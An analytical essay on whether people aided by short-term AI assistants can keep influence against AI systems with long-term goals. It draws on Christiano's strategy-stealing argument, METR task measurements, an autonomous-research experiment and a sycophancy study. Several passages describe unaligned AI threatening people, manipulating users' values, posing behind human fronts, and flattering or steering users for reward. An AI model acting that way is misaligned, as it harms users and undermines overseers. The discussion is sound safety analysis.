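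Barak described a software company in which an engineer, human or AI, has to make claims such as "this code will make our website faster by so much". A manager can check such a claim even if she can't follow the code. Christiano compared her to someone who knows nothing about software or logistics and has to oversee the senior engineers building Amazon, when those engineers care only about looking good today. He thought such arrangements work among humans because people build trust in experts over many years, and that a layperson would have no chance of settling an argument between two of the engineers. He was still fairly optimistic that AI systems checking one another's work could make a similar arrangement succeed, even beyond human level.

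People also lose something whenever they hand a task to an assistant. One reader noted that chatbots often don't do what their users want, while an AI system with the same abilities built in could use them without having to put a request into words. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, added that some short-term goals, such as defence against hackers, are hard to specify. Barak thought hacking was unusually well specified, since people catalogue and score security flaws and can check whether an attack works. Kosoy answered that a defender also has to worry about attacks nobody has thought to describe, such as one on the hardware, and that biological security is harder still.

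Another reader questioned what a human chief executive would add. Jeff Bezos could perhaps read 1,000 pages of reports in a day, all summarised by other people. An AI chief executive could take in Amazon's raw data, which the reader estimated at tens of millions of times as much, and might notice that two distant parts of the company could help each other. If the reports leave out anything valuable, the AI firm has an advantage. If the short-term systems analyse everything so well that their conclusions settle the strategy, the human only approves it, and the firm has combined those systems into a long-term planner.

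This seems a serious problem for the adviser model, though slightly less so for Christiano's version of it. He wants a person in charge because her aims are the ones that matter, and she can supply those without reading everything. But to keep the firm working toward her aims, she has to notice when a plan departs from them, so she needs to understand the plan to some extent.

Christiano also suspected that most long-range planning consists of short mental tasks, such as reasoning through a problem or revising a plan, applied to questions about the distant future. If so, assistants that do only short tasks can help a great deal with long plans, as his original suggestion requires. But then people can't count on a talent for long-range planning that machines lack.

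### How much further a better forecaster can see

Barak and Edelman first argue against Hypothesis 2 that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon gets longer. In weather forecasting, for example, an elaborate computer simulation easily beats a rule of thumb over a few days, but over a few months it does little better than the average for the time of year. They expect the same wherever large numbers of unpredictable people affect one another. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* applies a similar argument to battles and elections, which may be too complex for anyone to control, however clever.

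A little arithmetic makes the claim precise. Suppose a forecaster's first measurement is off by e₀, the error doubles every T weeks, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches L. The forecast then lasts for

h = T × log₂(L / e₀)

weeks. If the error doubles every week and starts at a hundredth of the useless level, the forecast lasts 6.6 weeks. A rival who measures a thousand times more accurately gets 16.6 weeks. She gains only ten weeks because a thousand is roughly ten doublings, and another ten weeks would take another thousandfold improvement.

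Both forecasters have usable forecasts for the first six weeks. From then through the seventeenth week, only the better forecaster does, and after that neither does. This fits one reader's remark that extra intelligence should help most at intermediate time horizons.

The result depends heavily on T. If errors double once a year, the same thousandfold improvement extends the forecast by ten years, which is long enough for most business plans. Some things are predictable much further ahead. Astronomers expect the Sun, for example, to last another seven or eight billion years. The formula also assumes that both forecasters understand equally well how the world works and differ only in their measurements. If one of them has a mistaken theory, her errors will grow faster, and a rival with a better understanding will gain more than ten weeks.

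Kosoy thought that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. She argued that a chaotic system loses all trace of its starting point if it can only move within limits, as the weather does. Technology and economic output have kept growing over long periods without settling down, and she thought a better planner would have plenty of opportunity to exploit that growth. Barak answered that a fairly simple rule captures the predictable part of such a trend, and that the rest is noise. Kosoy disagreed, saying that slow processes shape fast ones, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what to do now.

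But the bigger problem with the claim is that planners can correct their course as they go, like the car with sensors in Shah's comparison. Someone who measures again every week never relies on a forecast more than a week old, so if errors double weekly, her errors never exceed twice their starting size. A rival who also measures weekly, but a thousand times more accurately, keeps her errors a thousand times smaller, both this year and in ten years. The rival's advantage then doesn't shrink over time, although it may matter little if the larger errors were already small enough to stay on course.

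Planners can also keep their options open. One reader imagined an AI system that can't predict the distant future and therefore gathers money and power first and decides later how to use them. This might require no more than human skill at planning. Planners can instead make their surroundings more predictable. The bakery owner doesn't have to forecast rents for the next ten years if she can sign a ten-year lease.

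People with assistants also have all these options. Weekly corrections require only weekly forecasts, which short-term AI should be good at making. So the objections remove most of the reason to think chaos would protect the human firm, though they don't show that the AI firm would win.

If errors double every hour, as they might during a cyberattack or a stock-market panic, a chief executive who takes a day to approve each correction is too slow. She has to set a policy beforehand and let her assistants apply it. Slightly better forecasts can also decide a contest. One reader observed that an army that can forecast the weather a day further ahead than its enemy might win because of it. A trader with slightly better price forecasts can make a fortune.

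### Executives' test scores

Barak and Edelman support their first claim with Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. They reason that if long-range decisions mainly required the sort of ability that machines will have in abundance, companies and countries would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the average. Leaders' actual scores are far lower.

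| Occupation | Score (standard deviations above average) | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors score higher than the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much.

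Christiano called this the weakest point of the essay. Test scores measure only one kind of ability, experience matters a lot, and companies don't always choose the best person. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on ten unrelated qualities, and the tests measure one of them. Someone who is one in a thousand overall would, on average, score only about one standard deviation above the mean on the tests, even though a higher score always helps.

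The table also gives some support to the other side, since chief executives' scores rise with the size of their firms. One reader cited another study of the Swedish data that found a similar pattern for companies' assets and chief executives' pay, though the effect wasn't very large. In any case, differences among humans are weak evidence about machines with abilities far outside the human range.

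Edelman accepted that this might be the weakest part of the essay. He said good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning is very hard to find, and this was a major source of his doubts about its thesis. He added that even if cleverer chief executives would do better, short-term AI might make up the whole difference.

### Borrowing parts, and the lesson of chess

Under the second claim, people have another way to keep up. If systems with long-term goals turn out to be more powerful, people may be able to extract the parts responsible and use them for short-term work. Barak and Edelman point to early research that identifies useful components inside neural networks, including AlphaZero. They also mention that Stockfish, a chess program partly designed by hand, improved by borrowing ideas from AlphaZero and then overtook programs of AlphaZero's type. And since checking an answer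 is usually easier than finding one, a long-term system could perhaps explain its plans to people, much as universities now teach undergraduates quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover.

Christiano thought that extracting short-term parts from such a system looked extremely difficult, and that it wasn't clear how to do it even in principle. He didn't think Stockfish was a successful example. Edelman agreed that it would probably be extremely hard. Barak replied that developers might instead train systems with short-term goals from the start, and would then only have to make sure that the systems don't pick up long-term goals by accident. That would make the second claim, which has little support so far, unnecessary.

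Barak and Edelman report in a footnote that teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone in "advanced chess" tournaments in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human had become superfluous. This history is the hardest evidence to reconcile with their argument. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed also suggest that adding a human doesn't improve results when the AI is the better partner.

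However, chess suits machines unusually well. As Barak and Edelman note, a program has few legal moves to consider, and it can go back to an earlier position to try something else. The result of every game is also clear. In business, an AI system cannot run the same company over and over to find out which decisions made it fail. People should therefore stay useful for longer in business than they did in chess. How much longer depends on whether machines can learn good judgement where success is hard to measure.

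### How long a task AI systems can finish alone

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs to complete a task that METR predicts the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR bases its estimates on over a hundred software tasks. In May 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, but warned that the tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

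This means that the model succeeds roughly half the time on a task that would take an expert about two working days, not that it can run an office for two days. Suppose a plan consists of ten such tasks and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. A system that works alone and can't tell when it has failed gets all ten right about one time in a thousand. If someone can reliably recognise failures and order new attempts, completing all ten tasks takes about twenty attempts on average. The improvement comes from reliable checking, which an AI system could also do.

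In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On its original tasks, the time horizon had doubled about every four months. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR had the models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

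Equal steps on the scale used for these measurements aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly any harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So even if horizons double at a constant rate, AI systems may not be improving at a constant rate.

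Another problem is the choice of tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that testers prefer tasks they can mark mechanically as right or wrong, and so leave out the messiness of real work. He says that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI systems handling much shorter pieces of research than METR's chart suggests. The length of task that AI could handle with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts had implied. He used little if any data from Anthropic, which hasn't published as much detail.

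Naam's figures and METR's measure different things, so both may be right. For Barak and Edelman's two firms, the difference between clear-cut work and work that requires judgement matters more than the exact number of hours. AI systems are improving fastest at work that the human chief executive would delegate anyway.

### Six days of research without people

When the essay appeared, one reader offered to bet Barak on whether AI systems in, say, 2026 would be unable to work mostly on their own for long periods, and asked if he was predicting that. Barak answered that such systems would make progress in short stages that people could understand, just as a self-driving car would cross America by driving from one place to the next.

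In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that the data fed to a model for analysing tables have changed in character. The agent worked on each question for six days, with full access to the web, extra computing power for experiments and $3,000 to spend on using the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's results as if they were conference submissions.

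The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the original authors'. The authors found a few of the agents' minor findings interesting but firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents planned badly. The one working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches, but settled on one after five hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after tests that were too small to be conclusive, and never fundamentally changed course. Both had more than half their $3,000 left at the end, despite encouragement to spend it. Their papers also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a full review.

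Each agent could have another copy of the model review its draft, and none of these reviews, across some fifteen rounds, recommended acceptance. The reviews included many of the faults that the human experts later found most damning, but mixed them with many small complaints. The agents treated large and small faults as similarly important and responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to praise from the most lenient of their outside reviewing tools.

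A human research leader would see that one criticism out of twenty was fatal and tell the agent to start again, a step that was missing here. This gives the human firm an advantage, but it may not last. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can reliably judge research, developers could use their verdicts as rewards in training and make rapid progress. They couldn't tell whether their own reviewers were that good, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

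Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Still, nearly all the same failures appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. They plan to test newer models, whose results may be hard to predict. In a survey before the experiments, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents needed help with only one error.

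The experiment also didn't test a human and the agent working together. A researcher who spent an hour a day directing the same agent might have produced a good paper or only a less bad one. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, so their success doesn't show how much a little human direction would help.

### The division of work in an AI laboratory

AI companies come closest to Barak and Edelman's first firm. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers use the company's models mainly as assistants. Staff told METR that AI contributes to research mostly by helping people, not through fully autonomous work, although METR saw signs that such work would soon contribute more.

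METR estimated that Anthropic was by then improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. If that is right, the company would have been moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without the extra help from AI. Employees who answered informal polls thought that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

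A doubling would be a large gain from what is still mostly assistance. But Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

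The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better AI systems, less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but said it had no confidence in this conclusion.

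METR compared Anthropic now with Anthropic when its staff had weaker assistants. It had no laboratory without people for comparison, so its figures can't show whether Anthropic would go faster if the models also chose the research directions. The experience of Kirgis and colleagues suggests that it would go slower with models like the ones they tested. If that changes, a company that keeps people in charge of its research will work more slowly than it could, and its competitors may not accept the same delay.

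Even then, people might keep the top jobs for a while. Barak observed that voters and boards choose leaders largely because they trust them to serve their interests, so an AI candidate might have to be twice as good as a human to get the same position. Kosoy replied that an AI might well be better by a huge margin. She added that it could also pose as a human or work through a human front, and she expected plenty of people to volunteer for that role.

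## Keeping influence in competition with AI systems that have long-term goals

People with good assistants might plan as well as any AI system and still lose influence to one with a long-term goal, because most people don't know what they want for the world in a thousand years. Under Christiano's suggestion, they put off deciding, while AI systems with settled long-term goals buy up land, computers and companies to pursue them.

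Christiano thinks people can wait to decide what they want, because they can gather flexible influence, such as money or knowledge, that will be useful whatever they decide. In his view, what anyone can eventually achieve depends mostly on distant stars, where events take billions of years, and decisions made now speed up or delay space colonisation by only decades. So unless people cause their own extinction, the main thing they can change now is how much influence each set of values will have later. An assistant can help its user with this without knowing what she will choose, by keeping her share of influence from shrinking.

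The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor gives an example in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors* (priors are the beliefs someone starts with). Suppose the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, nobody knows which, and each solar panel absorbs only one of the two colours. If everyone together buys 60 million green panels and 40 million blue ones, and the user can afford a million, her assistant copies that ratio and buys 600,000 green and 400,000 blue. She will then own 1% of the working panels whichever colour the sun turns, though a correct guess would have given her a larger share. Taylor thinks the same method works when people disagree about how much the distant future matters or which parts of the universe are worth settling. The assistant needs no opinion on these matters, as long as it can tell what its rivals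 are acquiring.

### Ninety-nine groups against one

Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* expresses the idea mathematically. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI system with its own aims controls 1%. The people divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI system, and every group uses the same strategy as the AI system. Because all 100 players start with equal resources and play the same way, each can expect to end up with 1% of the total, so the people can expect to keep 99%.

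More generally, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least that fraction of the total. The 99 groups don't need to coordinate with one another, which helps because a small rival can probably spy on a large coalition more easily than the coalition can spy on it.

The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, a name that comes from game theory. It holds that a similarly sized group of people has an equally good version of any strategy the AI system could use to gain influence. For example, if a rival gets rich by trading, an aligned AI system can trade in the same way and put the money in its user's account. Christiano expects the aligned system to find its plans by the same sort of reasoning the rival uses, rather than by watching the rival.

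Taylor's theorem also assumes that the total is fixed, so nobody can destroy part of it, that the rules treat all players alike, and that people know how their rival chooses its actions. People must also have at least half of the players. Taylor proves that in some games a majority can take almost everything, so a minority has no guarantee.

Even a majority can end up with less than its proportional share if it doesn't divide evenly into groups of the rival's size. Suppose five players each have a dollar and pick red or blue, and those who pick the more popular colour hand their dollars to those who pick the other. Two players agree to pick different colours. The other three do best by splitting two and one, which leaves them with $2.50 of the $5, or half the money for 60% of the players. Two of the three can copy the pair exactly, but the third has no partner and loses their dollar. One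 of Taylor's readers pointed out that in such games a coalition of nearly two-thirds may get no more than half.

A bigger difficulty, which Taylor raises herself, is that the right way to gather resources depends on where one is and what one already has. People would have to copy how the rival turns its circumstances into a plan, and it isn't obvious how to infer that from its actions. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* distinguishes failing to understand a strategy from being unable to carry it out. Someone may know that AlphaGo searches an enormous tree of moves but be unable to search it in her head. Enough detail can make up for a lack of skill, though. An investment firm without machine-learning engineers could match a rival's trading program if it had the rival's code and data.

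Rohin Shah accepted that people who start with 99% of resources, have solved alignment and don't fight among themselves will probably keep that share. He was less sure how they would get into that position. In the scenarios he usually worries about, people deploy AI systems without solving alignment, and those systems get most of the resources.

### How quickly a small rival could catch up

Influence is relative, so people can grow much richer and still lose it. Suppose people start with 99 units of resources and a rival with 1. If theirs grow at a yearly rate h and the rival's at a higher rate r, the two sides are equal after

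t = ln(99) / ln((1 + r) / (1 + h))

years. At 10% for people and 15% for the rival, this takes about 103 years. By then people have roughly 19,000 times what they started with, but only half of the total, and after another 103 years they have 1%. If rapid automation raises the rates to 100% and 150%, the rival draws level after about 21 years.

A single loss, even a huge one, does less damage than permanently slower growth. If people lost nine-tenths of their resources at the start but then grew as fast as the rival, they would permanently keep about 91% of the total. A majority can also change the growth rates. If people taxed away a third of the rival's yearly gains in the first example, the rival would grow at 10%, the same rate as people, and never catch up.

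These calculations assume constant growth rates. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, and explores how the country leading in AI might produce over 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the analysis speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. One commenter on it thought that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. The commenter expected that the nation's secrets would rarely leak, because only AI systems in a data centre would know them.

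Davidson writes about countries, but accelerating growth would be just as much of a problem for the 99 groups. They could discover all of the rival's methods themselves and still fall further behind each year if they discovered them late.

### Goals that are easier to build for

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Lukas Finnveden, one of his readers, sorted most of them by cause. The first cause is that some goals are easier to pursue than others.

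Christiano considers AI alignment the most important of the eleven. If people can build clever AI systems but can't choose what those systems want, then building one is an excellent strategy for anyone who happens to share its goal and a terrible one for everyone else. Assistants that serve immediate goals are supposed to remove this disadvantage for people who don't share the system's goal. They may not remove all of it, because it is probably easier to train a system to raise a company's profits, which anyone can measure, than to train it to keep its user in meaningful control.

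Assistants that are only roughly aligned with their users may still serve them well enough. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who deals with several AI systems, each misaligned in a different way. It finds that competition among the systems can work in her favour if her aims are close to some weighted average of theirs. For example, a user who cares equally about price and quality might do well with one assistant that optimises only for price and another that optimises only for quality. This condition is easier to meet when the available models are more varied. But if every assistant also aims to keep her paying for its services, every weighted average of their aims will include that one. The result also covers only how well one user does with her advisers, so it doesn't show whether she can keep up with a rival that needs no advisers.

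Similarly, companies and government departments that pursue something measurable may outgrow those that pursue something subtler, and society could end up pursuing measurable goals too. Christiano worries less about this because he thinks a company is powerful mainly because its workers and shareholders want wages and dividends, and that bureaucracies are rather bad at defending themselves.

AI systems may also cooperate more easily than people. If their goals can be written down, several systems could agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it together, whereas people who haven't decided what they want have less definite goals to bargain over. Christiano thinks people have reasonable substitutes, such as dividing the proceeds of a joint venture fairly, voting on how to use them, or holding a lottery for control and bargaining before anyone knows who will win.

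### Dependence on living people

Some of the failures apply especially to the assistants that Christiano proposes. A machine that wants paperclips needs nobody's help to know what it wants. An assistant that wants whatever its user wants needs her to be alive and able to think. An unaligned AI system could therefore gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or to ruin the ecosystems that people live on. (Machines depend on fragile infrastructure of their own, so the advantage could also go the other way.)

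Narrow value learning makes an assistant easier to build because the long-term aims stay in the user's head, but the drawback is that she becomes the best target for an attack. The most ambitious kind of assistant could carry on without her, so killing her wouldn't defeat it. Christiano mentions protecting people by putting them into cold storage and reviving them later. He thinks this would work but almost certainly won't be necessary, and that most people would be very unhappy with a world in which it was.

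An attacker might change what the user wants instead of killing her. She could protect herself by talking to people only under strict controls, but Christiano expects most people to find isolation from one another much harder to accept than physical isolation from danger. (There is separate experimental evidence on how easily AI systems can change people's minds.) Even without an attack, some ideas may be easier to persuade people of than others. If it is easier to persuade people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to adopt subtler values, those who hold the simple view can gain influence by argument, and people with other values can't copy this advantage. Christiano considers this difference in persuasiveness more important than the user's vulnerability to attack, because it matters even before anyone has powerful AI.

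### Threats, recklessness and striking first

Taylor's theorem doesn't cover players who can destroy part of the total. If 1% of agents threaten to wreck the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% can't make an equivalent threat, because they would mostly be wrecking their own property. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this is, but could imagine it being "a big deal". He is less worried about reckless agents who use productive but dangerous technologies. He expects someone who wants to cause extinction to find it easier than someone who only risks it, though he agreed with Wei Dai that people who want an empty universe also have an advantage.

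Another reader thought the whole argument overlooked the advantage of striking first. In a gunfight, it is no use copying a "shoot first" strategy after your opponent has fired. This reader believed that current technology favours attackers so heavily that a group with as little as 0.25% of the world's resources would have a good chance of destroying everyone else. Someone replied that the assumption is that people have an equally good strategy available from the beginning, so they don't need to wait and copy one, and that Christiano had discussed such attacks under human fragility and recklessness. The objector answered that people can't strike first at a rival they don't know about, and that a sensible rival would hide.

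The reply interprets the assumption correctly, but this does little to support the hopeful conclusion. If all 100 equal players raced to strike first, a human group would win 99 times in 100, as Taylor's theorem implies, but nearly everyone in the other groups might be dead. Against this danger, copying is much less useful than another option Christiano mentions, having the majority stop the minority. The majority would need monitoring as well as strength, because it has to find the rival before the rival acts.

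### The remaining failures

People care about more than the distant future. Suppose they hold 99% of resources and an AI system holds 1%. If people devote only a tenth of their share to influencing the long run while the AI system devotes everything, 9.9% competes with 1%, and the AI system can expect about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that a majority could reverse by taxing those who save. Scruples about how to gather resources may be a greater disadvantage, since they can slow growth every year. In that case, he thinks strategy-stealing probably fails unless the majority agrees to suppress the unscrupulous.

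Dai found the first part of this too glib. If people would wish, after reflection, that they had cared more about the long run, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what the future might have held. Christiano replied that he does worry about people neglecting the future, and particularly that some might hand their resources to an unaligned AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

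In the past, the assumption failed mostly because people died and their descendants wanted different things. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future could do little to make later generations share them. This doesn't trouble Christiano much, because his own values exist only because earlier generations gave way to later ones. He also thinks machines may well be making most decisions within 60 years, which would make each handover of influence to a new generation optional. He raises the possibility that civilisations like ours exist inside simulations, which could make the best strategy very strange, but he sees no particular reason why this should favour unaligned AI.

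Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on. In a poll on the essay's page, the 23 named respondents gave a median probability of 28% that the approximation is good enough, and only four put it above 50%. These are the opinions of a few interested readers, but they seem to have found his list of failures more persuasive than his conclusion.

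### An assistant that respects its user's mistakes

Dai's main objection is that human users make many kinds of mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. An assistant that defers to its user will go along with those mistakes, so it will do worse than an AI system that correctly understands her long-term goals and plans for them with superhuman skill. Unaligned rivals will also look for her mistakes and exploit them. One such mistake is failing to understand complicated strategies, which people would need to understand to match these rivals. Dai concluded that there is "a fundamental tension" between corrigibility and long-term success.

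Suppose a rival AI system is quietly buying the rights to a mineral that will be essential in ten years. The user thinks the mineral is worthless and tells her assistant not to buy any. If the assistant obeys, she falls behind the rival, but if it buys the mineral anyway, she no longer controls what it does with her money.

Christiano answered that the user's short-term preference, in his broad sense, is for influence and control. She therefore wants her assistant to acquire whatever will be useful later, without drawbacks that she would consider serious. If she expects her rivals' purchases to be more useful than her own, the assistant serves her better by buying the same things. Even if it understood nothing about her, it should do no worse than a system looking for plans that help with many different long-term goals. Christiano thought it would be much better for the assistant to get into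 a strong position and ask her later than to estimate her values and optimise for them.

This works quite well for the mineral, and Taylor's solar panels show how an assistant might do it. Dai's chess example is harder. In a game against a superhuman program, he might know that his opponent was getting the better position, but he couldn't buy a matching share of it. His only remedy would be to hand every move to a program of his own that plays to win, instead of one that follows his ideas about how to win.

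Christiano said he was short of time, and his answer leaves this case open. A user could tell her assistant to gain as much influence as possible and let it choose every move. She might then keep up with her rivals, but somebody still has to notice when a move has a downside she would consider serious, and she can't follow the moves. If she has to approve them, she needs a quick and reliable way to judge them, and the experiments on AI-assisted judgement haven't produced one.

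The size of the disadvantage matters too, and neither Christiano nor Dai tried to estimate it. If deferring to the user lowered growth from 15% a year to 14%, a rival that started with 1% would need about 526 years to catch up. Christiano meant the arrangement to last only until people had better ideas, so a disadvantage that small would be tolerable. If deferring cut growth from 150% to 100%, the rival would catch up in 21 years, as in the earlier example. Dai's argument shows that deferring probably slows growth, but not that the effect is closer to the second case than to the first.

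### Whether good values can compete

In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith assumes people have solved the technical problem of alignment and asks whether good values would still lose. He separates labour from the values that direct it. For example, when a parent hires a security guard, the guard's labour serves the parent's values. Carlsmith is confident that in the long run people will be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. Their values might still be competitive if AI systems work on their behalf, which is roughly what Christiano hopes for.

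Some competition leaves every side worse off, as an arms race does, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help the sides agree to stop. He worries more about competition that one side is happy to continue. His example is agents with "locust-like" values, who care only about growing and consuming as fast as possible. They might burn nearly everything in a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A machine that wanted paperclips would accept a deal to slow down because it needs the galaxy to make them, but the locusts would have no reason to accept because they want to burn it.

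Less exotic rivals could also have advantages. They might be willing to lie, steal, or use methods that cause a great deal of suffering. They might also skip the reflection that would have led them to stop. The last advantage matters most for people with assistants, who plan to gather influence now and think carefully later about how to use it.

Carlsmith sees no remedy except to prevent such values from arising or growing strong. He admits that the necessary controls could bring tyranny or stagnation, but still believes that the best futures would require a good deal of such control. One commenter was less worried about the locusts, estimating a chance of perhaps 80% that space conflict favours defenders, so that leaving locusts alone would lose only about a fifth of the future's value. The same commenter thought that a race to launch space probes could do comparable harm by disadvantaging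 people who want more time to reflect. Carlsmith conceded that his example is "a little cheat-sy", because he chose the rival's values specifically to beat everyone else's. An actual competitor might have scruples or weaknesses.

An audience member pointed out that no locusts exist yet and that the first ones would be only partly locust-like. Carlsmith replied that pressure in that direction may already exist, since anyone who starts to value power or growth for its own sake may gain an edge over those who want it for something else. Christiano's assistants would face this pressure from the start, because they are instructed to gather influence and leave its purpose for later. The users who do best in the competition may be those who never choose a purpose.

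## How assistants change what their users want and can judge

Gathering influence now and deciding later how to use it works only if people can still decide well later. Christiano's suggestion relies on users to notice mistakes, change their minds and correct their assistants. But the assistants also supply much of what users know. An assistant that makes its user's judgement worse can still serve her immediate goals perfectly, because her goals will have changed too.

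All of this can happen without a hostile AI system. An assistant might flatter its user or persuade her to change her mind. She might come to depend on it and lose the skills she needs to check it, or the world might become too complicated for her to follow.

### Limits that may keep people's thinking safe

Christiano defended narrow value learning partly by arguing that an assistant could help its user deliberate by removing errors she would want removed. Wei Dai objected that this assumes people deliberate well because they have good preferences about how to deliberate, when they may deliberate safely only because they can't alter their own minds in every way they would like.

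Dai's example is a believer who wants to make himself 100% certain that God exists before he thinks any further. He can't, so he keeps thinking with his doubts intact and eventually realises that being 100% certain wasn't a good idea. A powerful enough assistant could give him the certainty he first wanted.

Probability theory explains why he might never recover. Suppose he is 99% sure that God exists (odds of 99 to 1) and then sees evidence that is a thousand times more likely if God doesn't exist. His odds fall to 99 to 1,000, so his confidence drops to about 9%. If he had started at 100%, no evidence could have changed his mind. If an assistant then tried to work out what he would want on reflection, it would be relying on the judgment of someone who can't reconsider this belief.

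Dai also quoted someone from his own community who, having just learned about "updatelessness", resolved to be updateless from then on. In decision theory, this means sticking to the policy that would have looked best in advance, whatever one has learned since. The person was later glad that they had been unable to commit to anything at the time.

Dai identifies a danger but doesn't show how common it is. An assistant could refuse to make irreversible changes to its user's mind, or insist on a long wait first, and most users would probably agree to such a rule beforehand. Gentler changes are harder to guard against, because nobody has a list of the limits that have kept people sensible, one of which may have been that others often refused to agree with them.

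### A preference that depends on whom one meets

A person may also have no settled preference for the assistant to respect. In *Humans are not agents*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines someone who doesn't want to live beyond a hundred, but every year wants to live until the next. If she always gets her yearly wish, she will live forever.

An assistant could ask her which preference should win. But Armstrong points out that people's views on such questions are often half-formed, and that how someone asks can change the answer. In his example, the assistant is arranging her diary and has to introduce her to one of two philosophers. Professor R. T. Long will advise her to follow her long-term preference, and Paul Kurtz her short-term one. Whichever she meets first will convince her for good, so an assistant that is trying to satisfy her preferences can't avoid choosing what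 they will be.

Reflection could lead a user to want to die by a hundred or to want to live forever, so asking what she would want on reflection doesn't settle which preference the assistant should serve. If developers reward the assistant for leaving her satisfied, it has a reason to steer her toward wanting to die by a hundred, because that preference is much easier to satisfy.

Armstrong's example is contrived, because it rules out a neutral option and makes the first meeting decisive. A real assistant could introduce both philosophers in the same week and warn her that the order might sway her. That would be much fairer, though one philosopher would still have to speak first. Assistants will also make thousands of smaller choices about what to mention and when, and few users will ask about the order.

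### Flattery

In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano listed ways an AI system might get a high reward without doing what people want. The simplest was to flatter and deceive them, which they would reward less if they thought about it more carefully.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 AI models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong. On average, the models told 51% of them that they were not at fault. The models also endorsed potentially harmful behaviour, such as deceiving someone, in 47% of the responses that took a clear position on it.

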